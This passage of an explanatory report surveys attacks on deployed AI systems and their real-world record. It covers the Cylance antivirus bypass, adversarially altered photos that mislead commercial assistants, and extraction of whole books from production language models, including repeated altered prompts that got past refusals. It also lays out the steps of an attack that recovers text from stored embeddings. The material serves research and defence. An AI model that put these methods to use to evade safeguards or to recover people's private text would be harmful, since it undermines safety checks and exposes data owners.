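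Skylight reported that the bypass worked for all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database. Cylance found a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) by the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws. Within three days, Cylance issued a patch that removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features, and advised customers not to rely on one layer of detection.

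Other researchers attacked Proofpoint's email protection by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it against the real system. Palo Alto Networks reported evading two detectors of malicious network activity. Vassilev and colleagues class all of these as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks by criminals.

A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, also used optimization against a live Microsoft service, according to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*. With access to the target model and its data, the team prepared adversarial examples offline, then submitted them through an exposed interface. An outsider would first have to steal the model or build a good substitute.

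### Altered images and commercial assistants

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the study of commercial assistants mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked six models, five times per picture, whether the event was real. In another test, they altered photos of ten public figures to make each pass for each of the other nine, producing 90 images. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

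| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Declines to identify people | Declines to identify people |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | Declines to identify people | Declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
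| Gemini (3 Pro Image Preview for events, 3.1 Pro for people) | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The last column also counts people the model would have failed to recognise in the original photo, so the column before it is a better measure of an attacker's control. The historical test used only eight pictures, and repeating a question about the same picture adds little evidence.

Some results were more worrying than misidentification. When the researchers altered a photo of an acne drug known to cause birth defects so that it resembled a prenatal supplement, five of the six models said in every trial that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Three image generators rejected all ten explicit images in their original form, but accepted 70% to 100% of requests with altered versions.

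The attack has weaknesses. Readable text in an image often led the model to the right answer, and the drug photo needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual. The changes are sometimes visible at high resolution, and a verbose assistant may mention something that is not in the picture. However, an attacker can test many versions privately and publish only one that works.

Zhang and colleagues told xAI, which makes Grok, about the problem in February 2026 and had received no reply when they published. They described attacks like theirs as something that might yet appear outside research. Their work is therefore classed here as a demonstration, although it used live products and methods that have been public for years.

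### No recorded criminal use of inversion

There appears to be no public record of a criminal using model inversion, either to infer an attribute or to reconstruct a class. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because an attack on a downloaded model would probably go unnoticed.

MITRE's definition, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Invert AI Model*, is cautiously worded and describes training data that attackers "could" reconstruct from the confidence scores an interface returns. It leaves out label-only and white-box attacks.

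Demonstrations on commercial services are scarce too. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues inferred survey answers from decision trees of the kind that BigML, a commercial prediction service, offered at the time. The face reconstructions described earlier show what an attacker could do with a similar commercial model, but a real service might differ in its training data, number of classes and outputs.

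### Books recovered from language models

The closest evidence from widely used products concerns language models, which can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers submitted many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

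The table shows one run per model for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost excludes the attempts to get past the first refusal.

| Model | Attempts to get past refusal | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
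| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the results are not a ranking. They are also an extreme case, since most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorized. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models had been trained, and the first step failed on every model.

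Memorization of famous books is a poor guide to the risk for private individuals. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that repetition in the training data makes memorization more likely. A bestseller may appear in the data many times, while someone's medical letter might appear once. The paper also cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but this range is too wide to work out how exposed any one person is.

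Extraction can happen without an attacker. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, in 2026 after finding that leading models were reproducing its reference answers almost word for word.

### When a match counts as extraction

A capable model can also produce a short passage by prediction alone. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing each suspected training passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training ended. The researchers score how readily the model produces each one and compute

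p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of unseen passages and k is how many of them score at least as high as the suspected one. With 99 unseen passages, none of which scores as high, p is 0.01. If the researchers accept only results with p at or below 0.01, they will wrongly report memorization for at most 1% of comparable unseen passages.

They applied the idea to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. The model correctly completed the next ten tokens (words or parts of words) for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of unseen passages. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives. False positives also affect attack accuracy for reconstructed faces.

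A model can also memorize text that an attacker has no practical way to extract. For books and the open model Llama 3.1 70B, the probability thresholds above which a 50-token passage counted as memorized lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. If the model gives a passage a probability of 10⁻²⁰, it has very probably memorized the passage, but an attacker would need about 10²⁰ attempts to see it once.

A current dispute is partly about the choice of threshold. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which studied models given extra training on novels, reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls that measurement invalid. The study counted matches as short as five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The researchers also generated roughly 100 times as much text as each book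 contained, using prompts with detailed summaries that often repeated the book's phrases, and they reported no tests on unseen books.

Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper also co-wrote the study of four commercial models and has developed rival measures, but readers can check the objections against the method. The 85–90% figure is not comparable with the 95.8% that Ahmed and colleagues reported under much stricter rules.

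### Text recovered from stored embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Companies store embeddings in databases so that software can find related documents quickly. A 2023 attack, vec2text, turned embeddings back into text, which some companies assume nobody can do. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the attack to newer commercial models. It works in four steps:

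1. Collect public passages and obtain their embeddings from the same model the victim uses.
2. Train one network to guess a text from its embedding, and a second to correct the guess.
3. Guess the text behind a stolen embedding, compute the guess's own embedding and compare the two.
4. Correct the guess and repeat, here up to five times.

They tested 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The attack exactly recovered 47.4% of the health questions and instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's mistral-embed, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. For general instructions, the rates were 24.5% and 18.5%. Training the two networks for the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

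The health texts were chatbot-style requests, not patient records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. The two studies used different texts and settings, so the drop from 92% does not show that newer embeddings are safer.

The attacker must already have the stored embeddings and be able to use the model that made them. Defences meant to protect stolen embeddings are weak. Adding enough noise to stop the attack also spoils the search results, according to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026). Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number, but the attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to length 1. For example, (3, 4) and (21, 28) both become (0.6, 0.8).

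### Three different kinds of leak

Wang and Luan list model inversion and training-data extraction as separate attacks, and embedding inversion does not recover training data. Even so, commentators sometimes cite results from extraction and embedding inversion as evidence that model inversion works on commercial products.

| | Class reconstruction | Training-text extraction | Embedding inversion |
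|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker recovers | A likeness of what one class has in common | A particular passage from the training data | A text that someone stored after training |
| What the attacker starts from | A label, usually with a generator | A prompt, often the start of the passage | A stolen embedding |
| How researchers check it | An evaluator or human judges compare likenesses | They compare the words with the original | They compare the words with the original |

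The distinction affects which defence is relevant. Limiting how much a model memorizes about individual records can reduce extraction, but it does not prevent class reconstruction. A company that stores embeddings mainly needs to protect the database, much as it would if it stored the texts themselves.

### Why the records differ

Payoff is probably the main reason for the difference. Someone who gets past an identity check can collect money straight away. In the California case, payments averaged nearly $19,000 per claim filed. *SpacePhish* (2022) argues that real attackers try to evade a detector only if the gain outweighs the effort and expense. They therefore prefer a simple change that works, such as blurring a logo, to a gradient that takes a week to compute.

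A face reconstructed by model inversion can be hard to sell, because the attacker starts with the person's name and, for many people, a real photo is easy to find. Attribute inference is similarly limited, since it often adds little to an ordinary statistical guess. Both attacks become more attractive when the information is valuable and available nowhere else, such as the face of someone on a secret watchlist.

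Criminals also have simpler ways to get personal data than model inversion. The man in the ID.me case had stolen details before he faced the camera. Anyone who gets far enough into a company's systems to copy a private model may also find the training records, and would then not need to invert the model. Embedding inversion is an exception, since a thief may find a database of embeddings without the original texts.

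But the records also depend on which attacks victims can detect. A benefits agency eventually notices a false claim, and an analyst can save a suspicious web page. MITRE suggests logging how people use a model as one measure against inversion, but logs cannot record an attack on a downloaded copy. An unknown share of the difference between the two records must therefore come from how easily each kind of attack is detected.

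### What European rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks", a broad term that would include model inversion, which the article does not name. The article does not set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy.

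These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, much of the evasion on record would fall outside them. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes biometric systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, and it does not include phishing or malware filters.

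In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside data protection law. For a model to qualify, the likelihood of someone obtaining training subjects' personal data, either directly from the model or through queries, must be insignificant, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Board expects developers to consider attacks including model inversion and attribute inference in testing, but the Opinion does not cover evasion.

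The Opinion has no separate start date because it interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. A developer who publishes a face-recognition model would find the Opinion's test hard to meet, because reconstruction still often succeeded against the defended models described earlier, even if the usual scores are too high. The developer has a stronger case if the same model is kept behind a restricted interface, because the Board also considers who can access it.
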